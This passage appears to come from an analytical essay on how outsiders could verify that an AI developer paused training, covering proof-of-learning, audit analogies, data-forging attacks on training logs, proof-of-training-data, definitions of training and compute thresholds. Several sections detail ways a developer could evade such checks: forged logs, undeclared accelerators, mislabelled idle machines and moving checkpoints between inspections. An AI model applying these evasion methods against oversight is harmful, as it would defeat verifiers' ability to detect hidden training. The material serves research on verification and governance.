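*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to computing. Verifiers must establish that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires them to account for the work of known data centres and make sure that nobody has hidden others. One approach in the paper uses techniques such as proof-of-learning to check whether declared workloads are reproducible. A separate check then compares the computation in those workloads with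 an expected total derived from sensors such as power meters. Proof-of-learning therefore helps to check a pause by making false declarations harder to sustain, but the check on the total is what could reveal undeclared work.

The comparison with auditing is limited because a secret training run may leave no supplier unpaid. When a company leaves an invoice out of its books, the supplier usually has its own record of the debt and a reason to reveal it, because it wants to be paid. A developer training in secret may use chips and data it already has, so no chip or data supplier is waiting for payment. The electricity company will have a record of the power used, but that record may not reveal the training, because accelerators also use a great deal of power when serving customers.

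Auditors sometimes ask outsiders to confirm that something is absent. The AUASB gives the example of asking a customer to confirm that it has no "side agreement" that would affect the company's revenue. A verifier could ask chip sellers and cloud providers similar questions, such as whether they have supplied the developer with machines that are not on its list. Their answers would be most useful for finding hardware, and the verifier would usually learn little from them about what the developer did with it.

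### Four attempted rescues

The developer could offer other evidence, most of it easy to produce. Four kinds look promising at first.

#### An unchanged weight hash

On day 0, the developer publishes a hash of the frozen model's weights file. On day 90, the verifier hashes the file again and gets the same string, so the file is identical to the one from the start of the pause.

The developer can train a copy, though. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in under three minutes. The developer could train the copy in the second hall for 90 days without affecting the original, or train a new model from random weights without using the file.

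A changed hash would not prove that training took place, either. Developers often convert weights to lower precision to make a model cheaper to run, and doing this to the frozen model would change its hash without any training.

#### A proof for the frozen model

The frozen model's proof-of-learning covers only training before day 0, so the verifier could also require a proof for every model the developer releases after the pause.

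A genuine proof for a new model establishes the minimum computation that went into it, and therefore the minimum time a given number of chips would have needed. The declared hall has ten times as many accelerators as the hidden one, so it could do the hidden hall's 90 days of work in nine. If the developer released a model of that size on day 95, the developer must have begun training before the pause ended or used undeclared accelerators.

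The developer could avoid this contradiction by waiting until day 100 to release the model, or by using it only internally. Even a developer in a hurry might be able to submit a forged proof of a much shorter run, because the attacks by Fang and colleagues needed so little computation.

#### An empty signed training log

The developer's chief executive could sign a log of all training during the 90 days that has no entries. The signature shows who is responsible for the log and lets anyone detect later changes. The signature would also make the lie easier to punish if evidence of a hidden run turned up elsewhere, and that may deter some developers.

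A training log is little more than a written denial when it is offered as evidence that no training happened. In ASA 500, the AUASB warns that asking questions alone is not ordinarily enough to show that there is no material misstatement. The PCAOB requires auditors who rely on a company's own information to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to keep it so. To test whether an empty training log is complete, the verifier would have to find out whether any training took place, which is what the log was supposed to show.

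Some logs can provide evidence that something did not happen. The AUASB's ASA 330 gives the example of users who have unauthorised access to an application but cannot reach or change the system logs that track access. If those logs contain no sign of the users, the auditor has evidence that they did not use the application. This works only if every use leaves an entry and the people under suspicion cannot alter the log. The paused developer's log meets neither condition, because the developer's own staff control the software that writes the entries and the second hall may not be connected to it.

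#### A duty to log everything

A regulator could go further and require the developer to log every computation on every machine, with commitments that let the verifier re-run any entry. This would make it much harder to hide training on the declared accelerators. Suppose the developer trains on 10,000 of its 100,000 declared accelerators and logs the work as serving customers. A tenth of the entries, measured by accelerator time, are then false. If re-running a false entry always exposes it, the chance that 100 random checks all miss the training is about 1 in 38,000.

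If the developer moves the same training to 10,000 undeclared accelerators, the log can be entirely accurate. It records nine million accelerator-days of real work and omits 900,000 accelerator-days of training. Because no entry is false, random checks cannot reveal the training, and neither can re-running all nine million accelerator-days.

The developer could also hide training on declared accelerators. Large data centres always have some machines that are idle or under repair, and the developer could log 10,000 accelerators that way while using them for training. An idle entry, like an empty training log, contains no computation for the verifier to re-run, so the verifier would need other evidence, such as a power reading, to test it.

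A duty to log everything is most useful when the verifier can independently estimate how much the log should contain, for example from the number of known accelerators and the work each can do in 90 days. Without that estimate, the verifier can find false entries but not missing ones.

### The burden of proving a negative

The same difficulty arises in agreements between states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls it an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as it can show that it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one. To show that it lacks a capability, it may have to provide a lot of varied evidence. It can give a credible account of what one team is working on, but it will struggle to show that no other team is doing forbidden work. Even if it has laws against the work and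 a record of enforcing them, the state itself could still be doing the work in secret.

Broad evidence is also more intrusive. A proof-of-learning can be restricted to a single run, but evidence about everything a developer's machines did would cover its customers' requests, its research and perhaps work for the military. Harack and colleagues describe similar conflicts in arms control. A main reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol is that inspectors would have had to gather information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because he worried they might reveal details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use against him. A developer that refuses to open a hall to inspectors might be hiding training, or it might likewise be protecting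 something unrelated to the pause.

Harack and colleagues identify three ways in which verifiers deal with the asymmetry:

- **They start from declarations.** There are only so many declared sites, objects and activities, and each declaration makes a concrete claim that a verifier can check. Declarations are useful even to a verifier with extensive data on hardware use, because it is very hard to classify workloads from such data alone, even when nobody is trying to disguise them.
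- **They look for omissions and inconsistencies.** These efforts run alongside the checks on declarations. They may uncover a violation, and the risk of discovery may deter one.
- **They account for a limited input.** If a verifier knows how much computing capacity exists, every part of it that verified declarations explain leaves less for undeclared work.

Declarations alone would leave the verifier in the same position as the duty to log everything would. Looking for omissions could reveal the second hall, but it is hard to know when to stop looking. Accounting for a limited input addresses this by measuring how much remains unexplained, if the verifier has the right total. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret chip production would make the total misleading. They argue that the verifier may still be able to estimate the uncertainty roughly, because a country that puts more money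 and skilled people into known chip production has less of both left for secret production.

#### Hales's reply

In *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), the philosopher Steven Hales argues that a negative can be proved to the same extent as anything else, contrary to common belief. He notes that one of the basic laws of logic, that no statement is both true and false, is itself a negative. Any provable claim can also be stated as a negative, since "P is true" is equivalent to "P is not false".

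Those examples concern logic, but a pause concerns events in the world, so Hales's argument about unicorns is a closer comparison. Hales argues that unicorns never existed because they would have left fossils, and nobody has found any.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Hales accepts that someone could ask for proof of the premises, but points out that this applies to arguments for positive claims too, and that demanding a proof for every premise would never end. The argument for a pause can take the same form:

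1. If the developer had trained a model during the 90 days, there would be a trace of it in record R.
2. There is no trace of training in record R.
3. Therefore, the developer did not train a model during the 90 days.

Whether this argument works depends on what R is. If R is the proof-of-learning for the frozen model, the first premise is false, because training in the second hall would leave no trace in it. If R is the developer's own log, the first premise is true only if nobody can train without creating an entry. If R is a verified account of what every accelerator did at every moment of the 90 days, any training on accelerators must appear in it, and the verifier can establish the second premise by working through the account. Harack and colleagues mention a related technique from logic, proof by exhaustion, which checks every possibility.

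Hales is right that a negative can be proved, but this kind of proof needs a closed and finite domain that somebody can search or account for. The accelerators on the developer's list form such a domain if the verifier can tell what each one did, but all the accelerators the developer could be using form one only if the verifier also has good reason to think the list is complete.

A lack of training records is weaker evidence than a lack of unicorn fossils, because a developer can delete its logs, write false ones or use machines that produce none, whereas unicorns could not have avoided leaving bones. The verifier therefore needs records that the developer cannot easily alter or avoid.

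#### When the search is incomplete

Hales also considers searches that leave some places unexamined. If people look all over the world for Bigfoot and find no credible evidence, a believer can still suggest that it is hiding in the next stand of trees. Hales replies that inductive arguments make their conclusions more probable but never certain, whether those conclusions are positive or negative.

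How much more probable depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the verifier's initial probability that the developer trained in secret, and d the probability that the search would detect such training. If the search finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the probability falls to

p′ = p(1 − d) / (1 − p·d)

Suppose a verifier starts with a 20 per cent probability that hidden training took place. A search that had a 50 per cent chance of finding the training, but found nothing, would lower that probability to about 11 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of detection it would fall to 2.4 per cent, and with a 99 per cent chance to 0.25 per cent. Checking the frozen model's proof-of-learning cannot detect training in the second hall, so the chance of detection, d, is zero and the probability stays at 20 per cent.

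The value of d can be low even when the domain is finite and the verifier visits all of it, because training can move between visits. A developer that knows when an inspector is coming can save a checkpoint, copy it to another hall in a few minutes and continue there. The PCAOB cautions auditors that observing a process provides evidence only about the time of the observation, and that people may behave differently when observed. An inspector who visits ten halls on ten different days could find no training in any of them even if a run was going on throughout. To rule that out, the verifier would need evidence from all ten halls covering the same periods.

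## Showing that particular data was not used

Some negative claims about training are much narrower than the claim that a developer has paused it. For example, a photographer might want to confirm that a company did not train its image model on one of her photographs. The verifier then has only one model to examine, and a full record of its training lists every batch of data. Researchers have tried to use such records to show that a developer never used a particular example, but they found that a developer who did use it can often produce a record that omits it.

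### Refuting a membership claim

Outsiders can sometimes use membership inference to work out whether a developer trained a model on a particular example. Models usually have a lower loss on their training examples than on similar examples outside the training set, so the simplest tests compare the model's loss on the example with a threshold. Stronger tests involve training substitute models, some with the example and some without, and checking which group the developer's model more closely resembles.

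Suppose such a test correctly indicates that the company used the photograph. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed that the company can respond with a training log in which the photograph never appears. The company takes its genuine log and replaces every batch that contains the photograph with one that doesn't, but that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. It leaves the recorded weights as they are. A verifier who re-runs the altered steps gets weights within tolerance of the next checkpoint, so the log passes as a proof-of-learning.

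The forged log shows that the company could have reached almost the same weights without the photograph, but it does not prove that the company left it out. Kong and colleagues argue that this possibility is enough to raise reasonable doubt in court. They also outline, but did not test, the reverse trick, in which a company accused of excluding certain data inserts it into the log.

### Forgeability

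The method relies on a property that Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, named forgeability. Let U(W, B) be the weights that result from updating weights W with batch B. A dataset D′ forges a dataset D if, for every step t of any genuine log made with D, someone can assemble a batch B′(t) from D′ such that

‖W(t+1) − U(W(t), B′(t))‖ ≤ δ

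where δ is the verifier's tolerance. In the photographer's case, D′ is the original dataset without her photograph.

Such batches exist because each update is an average over the examples in a batch. In a batch of 100 images, one photograph contributes only a hundredth of the average. Larger batches also resemble each other more closely. If σ² is the total variance of the updates that single examples produce, the probability that a batch of b examples gives an update at least ε away from the overall mean is at most

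σ² / (b·ε²)

A batch a hundred times larger therefore lowers this bound a hundredfold. Thudi and colleagues proved that, as batches grow, it becomes almost certain that two datasets drawn from the same source can be used to forge each other's logs. This holds for any tolerance above zero, provided that the number and length of the possible logs stay limited.

Their forging algorithm draws random batches that leave out the unwanted example, computes the update for each and keeps the one that comes closest to the recorded weights. They tried it on LeNet5, a small network that classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged updates missed the recorded weights by about 10^−6. When they restricted the search to a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 10^−4.

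Kong and colleagues extended the method so that a company could prepare a refutation for every image it had trained on. With 50,000 images and 200 candidate batches per training step, forging each log separately would take 10 million gradient computations at each step. Sharing forged batches and logs between images reduced this to about 5,400.

They tested the method on LeNet5 with MNIST and on two larger networks, with 1.5 million and 5.75 million weights, using CIFAR-10. A refutation counted as valid if the model from the forged log was close enough to the original that membership tests produced the same results for both. By this measure, they could refute the use of about 99 per cent of the MNIST images and 88 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. They did even better against the two membership tests designed to produce few false positives.

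The method fails for unusual examples. In a simple model such as logistic regression, the update from a single example moves the weights in the direction of that example. If the photograph has a feature that no other image in the dataset shares, no substitute can move the weights in that direction. The photographer could also detect the forgery if they knew exactly how many images the company had used, because the forged log draws on a dataset with one image fewer.

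### Proving that a model has forgotten

Privacy law raises a similar problem. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can withdraw permission for a company to use their data, and the company may then have to remove the data's influence from its models, a process called machine unlearning. The most thorough method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights to approximate the result of retraining.

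To try to prove that it had retrained, a company could submit a proof-of-learning whose batches do not include the withdrawn data. Thudi and colleagues rejected this idea because the company could forge the log and keep its old model unchanged. Unlike a thief who has only the final weights, the company already has a genuine history and needs to alter only the steps that used the withdrawn data.

The final weights cannot show whether the data was used either. If training with or without the data can produce the same weights, a company can do nothing and still meet a definition of unlearning that requires the weights to be close to those of a retrained model. Thudi and colleagues concluded that a company can make auditable claims only about the procedure it followed, and that an outsider has to check that procedure.

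Stricter rules about logs would be of limited help. A ban on altering a log would not stop the company from writing a new one. A rule that allows the company to train only once might prevent this, but Thudi and colleagues thought it would be difficult to enforce. A verifier would have to know that the company had done no other training, which is the same problem as verifying a pause.

Another approach is to build the record during training. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the trainer produces a cryptographic chain of records that it can extend but not rewrite, and verifiers can query the chain to check whether a given sample was used. If the training data are open, they can check for both inclusion and exclusion. If only the weights are open, the method still protects against undeclared additions such as test questions. The chain makes it harder to falsify a run's history afterwards, but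 it covers only the run for which the trainer produced it.

### Whether exact arithmetic exposes a forgery

The forgeries described so far all need some tolerance for error. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta and colleagues studied forgery with no such tolerance. They found conditions under which a forger cannot exactly reproduce an update with different data. A verifier can check these conditions at individual checkpoints. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including some that the earlier methods had classed as forgeable. Small errors in single steps also grew during training until the final models were noticeably different. In a talk on the work, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to resolve copyright disputes over training data.

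Verifiers often have to accept some error because different hardware rounds differently. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the error in honest logs with the error in forged ones. Re-running an honest LeNet5 log on the same GPU gave errors of about 10^−8 with normal settings and exactly zero with deterministic ones.

When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at standard precision, and still about 100 times as large with bfloat16, a less precise number format. Replacing a single example was easier. In batches of 100 with bfloat16, the forged error was sometimes no larger than the honest one, depending on the example and the stage of training. Forging was hardest when the model still had a high loss on the example, as it often does early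 in training. An example usually appears in every epoch, so the forger has to succeed each time. Suliman and colleagues concluded that a well-informed verifier can detect the existing attacks.

The verifier still has to choose a tolerance. An honest log made on a Tesla V100 and re-run on an RTX 4090, another Nvidia GPU, could be off by 10^−6 even with deterministic settings. A verifier who had only tested the RTX 4090 and set the tolerance at 10^−8 would reject that log. Raising the tolerance to 10^−6 would admit the log but might also admit forgeries with errors of about that size, like those of Thudi and colleagues. The rounding method of Srivastava, Arora and Boneh would avoid this dilemma on the GPUs where it works, because it makes those GPUs produce identical results.

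Even exact agreement would not rule out forgery, because different data might give the same update. Suliman and colleagues proved that this cannot happen with single training examples in a fully connected network, a simple type in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. But infinitely many larger batches can give the same update if the forger can use any real numbers as data. A forged image must have whole-number pixel values between 0 and 255, however, and nobody knows an efficient way to find a matching batch that meets this condition. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible.

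Two papers also suggest that forging can be made difficult. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, for linear regression, the data points that exactly reproduce a given non-zero update form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen point has zero probability of being one of them. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning that include defences against two known forging methods. Neither result rules out forgery for large language models in general.

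To show that one photograph was not used in a training run, the verifier also has to re-run every step. If the company used it in one of 18,000 steps and forged the record of that step, a verifier who re-ran a random 1 per cent of the steps would miss the forgery 99 times in 100. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that re-running every step may be impossible for large models trained on web-scale data.

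Even with a complete and genuine log, the photographer, or a novelist in her position, might not be able to tell whether her work was used. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes membership in a training set as an inherently fuzzy concept. An auditor might search the data for exact passages from a novel and find none, even though the developer had trained on a paraphrase or a translation. Anyone claiming that a developer did not use certain data therefore has to specify which near-copies count.

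### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a broader check, called proof-of-training-data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The prover must show that a particular dataset produced the model. This is stricter than proof-of-learning, because a developer hiding forbidden data may be willing to do more computation than the original training took.

The verifier receives a transcript of the full training data in order, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. To make a second training history harder to invent, the protocol derives the initial weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. If a developer removes one document from the transcript, the hash changes, and so does the order in which the data should have appeared.

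#### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

The verifier can check the order without repeating the training, because language models temporarily remember what they have just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d)

where d is a passage of training data and W a checkpoint. Memorisation of a passage is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, then fades. If the transcript places the passage in the tenth segment of training, M should jump between the ninth and tenth checkpoints.

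The verifier can use the same effect to detect missing data. It sets a threshold so that 10 per cent of held-out passages have a smaller jump in M. Few of the passages that the model trained on should fall below this threshold. If the developer secretly skipped half of a segment, the skipped passages should behave like held-out ones, so at least 5 per cent of the segment's declared passages should fall below it. Dividing that 5 per cent by 10 per cent gives 0.5, an upper estimate of the share skipped.

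Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They simulated developers who skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's data. The test distinguished honest segments from even the small omissions when it sampled only 1 per cent of the training data. A high estimate does not prove that data are missing, so the verifier would re-run the suspicious segment to check. At this sampling rate, the new tests would add about 1.3 per cent to the computation used in training, not counting re-runs.

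#### Data the developer did not declare

Undeclared additions are harder to find. When Choi and colleagues added 50 per cent more web text to one segment, the memorisation test showed no difference. The verifier can only test for passages it already has, and a developer hiding data will not provide the hidden passages.

The additions did leave an indirect trace, because extra training moved the weights further than usual between two checkpoints. The verifier could detect this when the developer added 50 per cent more text from the same source, or 5 per cent from a different one (computer code from GitHub). Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so even the smaller addition was about 25 million. If the developer spread the additions over the whole run, no single segment would stand out, but re-running a few random segments would show how far the weights should have moved. A developer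 who compensated by skipping an equal amount of declared data would risk failing the test for missing data.

Choi and colleagues do not establish the smallest addition that the verifier could detect. They acknowledge that the tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations. A novel of 100,000 tokens, for example, would be 0.02 per cent of a segment. A developer might also hide a larger addition by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported, though Choi and colleagues did not test this. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist before training begins, so the developer cannot fix their order in advance.

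### From one model to a pause

Work on forging shows that several training histories can lead to nearly the same weights. A valid history therefore does not rule out the others without further evidence. If a verifier checked every step, found an exact match at each one, and had evidence that no different batch could have produced it, they could prove the limited claim that the developer did not use a particular example in that run.

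A verifier has much less evidence for checking a pause than for checking whether a known model was trained on particular data. In the disputes over photographs and novels, everyone knows which model is in question, and any undeclared data must have affected that model's weights. The 25 million tokens of code were detectable because they changed weights that the verifier could measure. Training a separate model in a second hall would not change the frozen model's weights, and the verifier would have no checkpoints of the hidden model to test.

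## Writing a no-training claim that can be checked

A verifier can test a claim about a pause only if both sides have agreed on what would violate it. "We stopped training" doesn't specify which activities count as training, which hardware and period the claim covers, how small a run it rules out, or how often the checks may be wrong. In each case, a broad choice is more useful to the developer's rivals, but a narrow one is usually easier to check and interferes less with the developer's ordinary business.

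### Which activities count

The narrowest no-training claim in current use covers only pretraining, as in Anthropic's promise about its next model. Pretraining runs are harder to hide because they are large, and the developer can still improve its existing products with reinforcement learning. Those improvements can be considerable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

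If reinforcement learning counts as training, the definition has to cover both the model's attempts at tasks, which are inference, and the weight updates that follow. Otherwise a developer could generate the attempts on declared accelerators, report them as inference, and make the updates on a small undeclared cluster.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, raises the same problem. Suppose a model with a trillion weights generates a trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on them. Generating the text takes about two FLOP per weight per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A definition that covered only the weight updates would miss about three-quarters of the work, and about 190 undeclared accelerators could do the training in 90 days.

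Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Developers use it to correct faults, and customers use it to adapt models to their own needs, so a complete ban would be disruptive. But exempting anything called fine-tuning would be risky, because a developer could describe almost any continued training that way. A limit on the amount of computation works better. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of a 10^25 FLOP training run.

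The broadest definition would count everything an AI company does. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider this definition for limits on computing that improves AI capabilities, but they prefer a narrower one so that companies can use the remaining computing for safety and outsiders still have access to the models. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they treat activities that need little computing as negligible. They also want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities.

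In a pause on training, it is harder to pass training off as something else if the pause defines training by a computation's result rather than its method. Training can then mean any computation that sets or changes a model's weights in response to data, a score or another model's outputs, and any computation that produces those inputs. This definition covers methods that use no gradients, such as making random changes to the weights and keeping those that raise the score. It needs an exception for converting weights to lower precision, because some conversion methods use sample data. It doesn't cover ways of improving an AI system without changing its weights, such as giving it better tools.

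### Why reading the code cannot settle it

With a definition agreed, a verifier might hope to read the developer's programs and pick out the ones that train. No procedure can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, concerns any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for all programs, which of them have the property. For training, the argument goes like this:

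1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will output a newly trained model.
2. Take any program P. Write a second program that runs P, discards the result, then trains a small model and outputs it.
3. The second program outputs a trained model if P eventually finishes, and outputs nothing if P runs forever.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

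The theorem still allows a verifier to classify particular programs, and most ordinary training code is easy to recognise. It also doesn't strictly apply to a real computer with limited memory during a 90-day pause. In principle, the verifier could run every program for 90 days and check the output, but that would take as much computing as the developer has. But in practice, a developer with something to hide can write deliberately obscure code or use a training method the verifier has never seen. Some programs also train only when they receive certain inputs. For example, an interpreter carries out whatever instructions are in a file, so whether it does training or inference depends on the file.

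Practical schemes therefore restrict what may run. A verifier could accept only programs written as a fixed graph of operations with limited depth, which always finish and are much easier to analyse. It could also approve a list of programs and model weights, and treat anything else as a breach without having to show that it trains a model. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) includes a scheme of this kind but warns that the closest precedent, digital rights management for films and software, has a poor record. Another approach limits the data and arithmetic that go into each computation, so that a large training run cannot fit, and does not require reading the programs. All of these approaches will block some legitimate work, but the verifier does not have to understand every program.

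### Which hardware and which period

A claim about the 100,000 accelerators on the developer's list is the easiest to check because the verifier knows where they are. Rivals will want the claim to cover unlisted machines too, because companies can get around almost any limit on the inputs to AI research by using computers that nobody effectively monitors, as Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

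A no-training claim should give separate confidence figures for listed and unlisted accelerators, because a single figure would hide a difference in the evidence. A verifier can examine listed accelerators, but it has to search for unlisted ones and may never know how good the search was. To rule out 10^25 FLOP of training in total, the verifier can check each group for 5 × 10^24 FLOP, since a developer who did 10^25 must have done at least half of it on one of the two groups.

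A longer period catches slower training. A thousand hidden accelerators can do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is below the limit, but 1.3 × 10^25 in a year, which is above it. Consecutive short claims also leave a gap at each boundary. A developer could do 4 × 10^24 FLOP of a run at the end of March and the same amount at the beginning of April without exceeding the limit in either quarter. Applying the limit to any 90 consecutive days would close the gap, but the developer would have to keep its records for longer.

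The period a no-training claim covers should not begin until the verifier's checks are in place. OpenAI did not disclose its September pause until the end of November, so a verifier could have used only whatever records happened to survive.

### How small a run to rule out

The developer's capacity over the period gives a sense of scale. With 100,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), it is

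100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

| Size of run | Share of 90-day capacity | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32% | 32,000 for 90 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.2% | 3,200 for 90 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.32% | 320 for 90 days |
| 10^21 FLOP | 0.0003% | 1 for 29 days |

To hide a training run of 10^26 FLOP on its listed accelerators, the developer would have to invent an explanation for almost a third of their work. It could hide a run of 10^25 FLOP by reporting the capacity used as spare or under repair. In an example disclosure by Dean and Larsen, 7 per cent of a company's computing capacity is idle, more than twice what the smaller run would need.

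The calculation depends on which number format the developer uses. Many accelerators can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using 8-bit numbers would double the capacity and halve the shares in the table. The claim therefore has to specify how to count operations in different formats.

A high limit is easier to verify, and 10^26 FLOP has some standing as a regulatory threshold. Anthropic called it a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That compute includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes. A developer could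 have trained any of these models during a pause and truthfully claimed that it had done no run that reached 10^26 FLOP.

The largest models may have needed more compute. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods could train a model of the same level with about 10^26. If so, a new run using those methods would barely reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

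Anthropic has recommended a regulatory compute threshold of 10^25 since June. According to 凤凰网, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Measuring either requires a model to test, so a claim about hidden training runs has to use computation as a substitute.

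Another option, proposed by Dean and Larsen, is to limit work on AI capabilities to 15 per cent of a company's total computing. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. In the example, 15 per cent of capacity comes to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, enough for four training runs of 10^25 FLOP each. The cap would therefore slow a developer down but would not support a claim that it had stopped training.

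For a pause, a low limit on the total is still better than a limit on each run. With a limit of 10^25 per run, a developer could do 30 runs just under the limit in 90 days, or split one large run into stages and report each as a separate run.

### Why the limit has to fall

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If a capability takes C FLOP today and training becomes g times more efficient every year, then after t years it takes

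C(t) = C / g^t

Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares models with earlier ones that they matched using less training compute. The yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but there were too few data points for the method to be reliable. The title of *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a rate of 60, although one participant in the discussion thought that even 16 to 26 might be slightly high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts improvements in the core learning algorithm at about 30 per cent a year since 2018, excluding other progress such as better handling of long texts.

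Applied to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, these rates give very different results:

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | FLOP needed after one year | Share of the example's 90-day capacity | FLOP needed after two years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 25% | 5.9 × 10^25 | 19% |
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 16% | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8% |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.4% | 2.8 × 10^24 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10^25 | 3.2% | 10^24 | 0.3% |
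| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.5% | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.009% |

If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, the computation needed would fall by 36 per cent even within a 90-day pause. A lower limit at the start can allow for this in a short pause. A pause of a year or more needs a schedule of falling limits, and checks that become more sensitive as the limits fall.

Small projects may benefit less from these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that training became about 3,360 times more efficient over roughly a decade, or a little more than twofold a year, but that the gain could be only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP. For models the size of 2023's, the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A secret project that could run only tiny models would have missed most of that benefit.

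### Small experiments

Efficiency gains come from research, so a pause that allows research will make its own limit obsolete sooner. A broad no-training claim would therefore cover experiments too. Scher examines whether anyone could verify such a restriction, without taking a position on which research to prohibit. Earlier work that Scher cites found that about half of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. Few consumers own that much hardware, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that size in the world.

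An experiment of 10^21 FLOP would use about 1/300,000 of the 90-day capacity of the example developer's listed accelerators, so a claim that no such experiment took place would be practically impossible to check by looking at the chips.

Scaling up a discovery is harder to hide than making it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them with more computing. Scher suggests reviewing all training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A group that made a discovery on a few hidden accelerators would then risk exposure when it scaled the discovery up on a monitored cluster. The review would not help if the group also had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem.

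This review is one of 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue. Eight concern covert projects, twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves to the verifier, five concern the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Many of the mechanisms rely on people instead of chips. For covert projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to help most. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Only some thousands or tens of thousands of people can currently advance frontier AI, so there are few to interview or protect. That advantage will shrink as AI systems take over the research, because AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than people.

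Scher guesses that a credible legal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative and is unsure how well countries could verify a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher helped write, would keep research restrictions as narrow as possible so that people could still build safe, specialised models. A developer's claim about its computing can likewise exclude very small experiments that fall below a stated limit. Any promise to stop those experiments belongs in a separate statement, which should be supported by interviews and whistleblower protections and should not give a numerical confidence figure.

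### What chance of error to accept

Checks can fail by missing a forbidden run or by accusing an honest developer. The claim needs a maximum rate for each.

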